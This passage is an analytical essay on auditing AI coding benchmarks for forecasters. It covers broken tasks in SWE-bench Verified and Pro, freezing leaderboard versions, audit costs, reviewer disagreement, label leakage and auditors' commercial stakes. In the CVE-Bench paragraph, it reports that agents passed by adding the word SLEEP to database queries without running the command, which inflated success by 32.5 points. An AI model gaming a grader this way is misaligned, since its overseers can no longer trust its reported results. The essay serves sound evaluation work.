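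Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Verified. Five months later, OpenAI also reversed its position on SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra notes that neither reversal produced an audit trail. For Pro, OpenAI published the share of broken tasks but not the label for each one, so outsiders can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score, or check whether they agree with the labels.

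The second score is useful, but forecasters should compare it only with other scores on the same subset. Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks their tool had flagged raised average scores on Verified by 9.9%. Agents tend to fail flagged tasks, so some of the increase may come from removing hard tasks rather than from correcting errors in the first score.

Zhu and colleagues had already proposed many of these disclosures in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover whether a task can be solved only with the skill it is meant to test, whether a pass means success, and whether the owner reports the benchmark's limits. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

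The checklist has also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. One attack uses the database command SLEEP, and the grader counted the attack as successful if that word appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. Agents could pass by adding the word anywhere in a query, which inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 points. Zhu and colleagues fixed this and another fault they had found with the checklist.

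A completed checklist describes a benchmark at one date. It doesn't estimate how many tasks are broken, so it can't replace the random sample.

### What do forecasters need beyond a fair ranking?

A leaderboard can rank current models fairly only if they all run under the same conditions. Using it to measure a trend means keeping those conditions the same for models released years apart, which is much harder.

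The leaderboard needs to freeze the version of everything that affects the score, including the tasks, tests, containers, scaffold and token limits. It should also record which company hosted the model and when, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some hosts replace a model with a different version under the same name without telling users.

Epoch AI keeps a useful public log of its changes to Verified. After the large upgrade of February 2026, it recorded three smaller ones, including a fix for an error in counting Google models' reasoning tokens. Each time, it noted that it did not expect existing scores to change. Rerunning two or three old models after each update would test that expectation.

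After a larger change, the leaderboard should rerun enough old models to estimate how far the scores have shifted. When CAIS compared two scaffolds on Pro, three OpenAI models gained 4.2, 12.4 and 14.7 points. The average gain is 10.4 points, with a standard deviation of 5.5 between models. If other models vary as much, the standard error of the average shift is

5.5 / √n

where n is the number of models that ran in both versions. It is 3.2 points with three models and 1.4 with sixteen. The same overlap is necessary when a new benchmark replaces an old one, and the models should cover a wide range of ability, because weak and strong models may shift by different amounts. Some should have publicly available weights (the files needed to run the model), so that testers can still run them after developers have withdrawn their other models.

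If a leaderboard has kept every patch, it can correct past scores after a repair to the tests by regrading the patches. It needs new runs only if the prompt or the scaffold changes. The leaderboard should keep the original score beside the corrected one, so that people can still judge an old forecast by the benchmark version it was about.

Freezing a benchmark also preserves its faults. This is often acceptable for a trend line, because a constant error distorts the rate of change less than an intermittent one. A leaderboard can run the old and repaired versions side by side for a while, so that forecasters can extend the old series while they learn how the two compare.

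A series of scores also needs an owner who will continue it. Scale AI's *Coding* criticised the lack of standard methods for comparing scores over time and offered 1,000 prompts as a uniform test, but Scale AI had discontinued the leaderboard by March 2025. Princeton University has paused adding new models to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard while its team studies how reliable agents are.

### What does an audit cost?

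Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each on average, but costs vary widely. On a small subset of Verified, the Princeton website lists $464 for one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,351 for Claude Opus 4.1. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark because it expected to pay about $20,000. Rerunning dozens of old models after every change would be too expensive for many leaderboards, so they have reason to make few changes and choose a fixed set of models to rerun.

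An audit can use fewer human reviews than the Pro audit did. In that audit, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for 1,430 reviews in total. Assigning three reviewers to each of 100 randomly chosen tasks would take only 300 reviews. That sample would find fewer broken tasks but give a better estimate of the overall share that are broken.

### What if the reviewers disagree?

Auditing more tasks won't settle a disagreement about what counts as broken. If one team finds 10 broken tasks in a sample of 100 and another finds 16, the 95% intervals for the share of broken tasks are 5–18% and 9–25%. Unless the teams can settle the difference by running code, a forecaster should allow for anything from 5% to 25%.

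The teams can narrow this range by agreeing on definitions in advance and having a third reviewer decide disputed cases. They should still publish each reviewer's original label, because a single final label hides the difference between a task that all five reviewers called broken and one that only three did.

### Can published labels leak the answers?

A useful label for the pylint task in Verified would include the fact that the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, and a model trained on that label would know the hidden requirement. Under Ganhotra's rule, leaderboards should publish this kind of detail, and Wang and colleagues have published their tool's findings with the evidence for each fault.

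Publishing the details of a faulty task is less risky if the leaderboard has retired or removed it. For tasks still in use, auditors could publish each task's name and type of fault, and share the details only with other auditors. Anyone could then recalculate a score, but the public couldn't check the judgment behind each label.

Princeton University encrypts the logs it publishes so that programs collecting training data from the web don't pick them up. It also publishes the decryption software, so the encryption protects against accidental exposure but not against a developer who wants the logs.

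Held-out tasks, which the benchmark's owner never publishes, offer stronger protection. The owner can run each model on both the public and held-out tasks and track the gap between the two scores over time. A steady gap may only mean that one set is harder, but a growing lead on the public tasks is a sign that models are learning them.

### Do the auditors have a stake in the result?

Most large audits of coding benchmarks come from companies with something to gain. OpenAI sells coding models, and The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI was building its own non-public tests when it recommended abandoning Verified. Datacurve published its criticism of Pro alongside a competing benchmark, and Scale AI helped repair a benchmark it had created.

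An auditor's commercial interest doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to check them. Wang and colleagues' tool flagged both tasks OpenAI had used as its main examples, without access to OpenAI's article or the original pull requests. OpenAI's later audit also went against its earlier advice to use Pro. The overall error rates are harder to confirm because they depend on which tasks OpenAI chose and how strictly it judged them.

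Academic auditors have fewer products to sell but may still depend on the companies whose models they test. Foundations and Princeton University fund the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, while OpenAI and Google gave it free use of their models. This free access doesn't necessarily affect the results, but either company could withdraw it.

Better procedures can reduce the effect of an auditor's stake in the result. An outside group can draw the random sample so that the auditor doesn't choose the tasks. Reviewers can judge patches without knowing which model wrote them. A second team with different interests can repeat part of the review, and the auditor should publish how often the two teams agreed.

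### What about benchmarks that no outsider can see?

Companies increasingly announce results on internal benchmarks. Ganhotra lists OpenAI's Expert-SWE, Cursor's CursorBench, and an internal coding evaluation on which Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model. Outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair, whether the tasks changed between models, or whether the company tried several benchmarks and reported the most flattering one.

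A company can keep its tasks secret, which limits contamination, and still allow an audit. An independent auditor could review a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of tasks, the estimated error rate and the results of several runs. The company could also publish a hash of the benchmark, a short code computed from its files that changes if anyone edits them. Matching hashes would show that two models were tested on the same files, without revealing the tasks.

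A forecaster can give such a benchmark some weight if the auditor also has results for older models.
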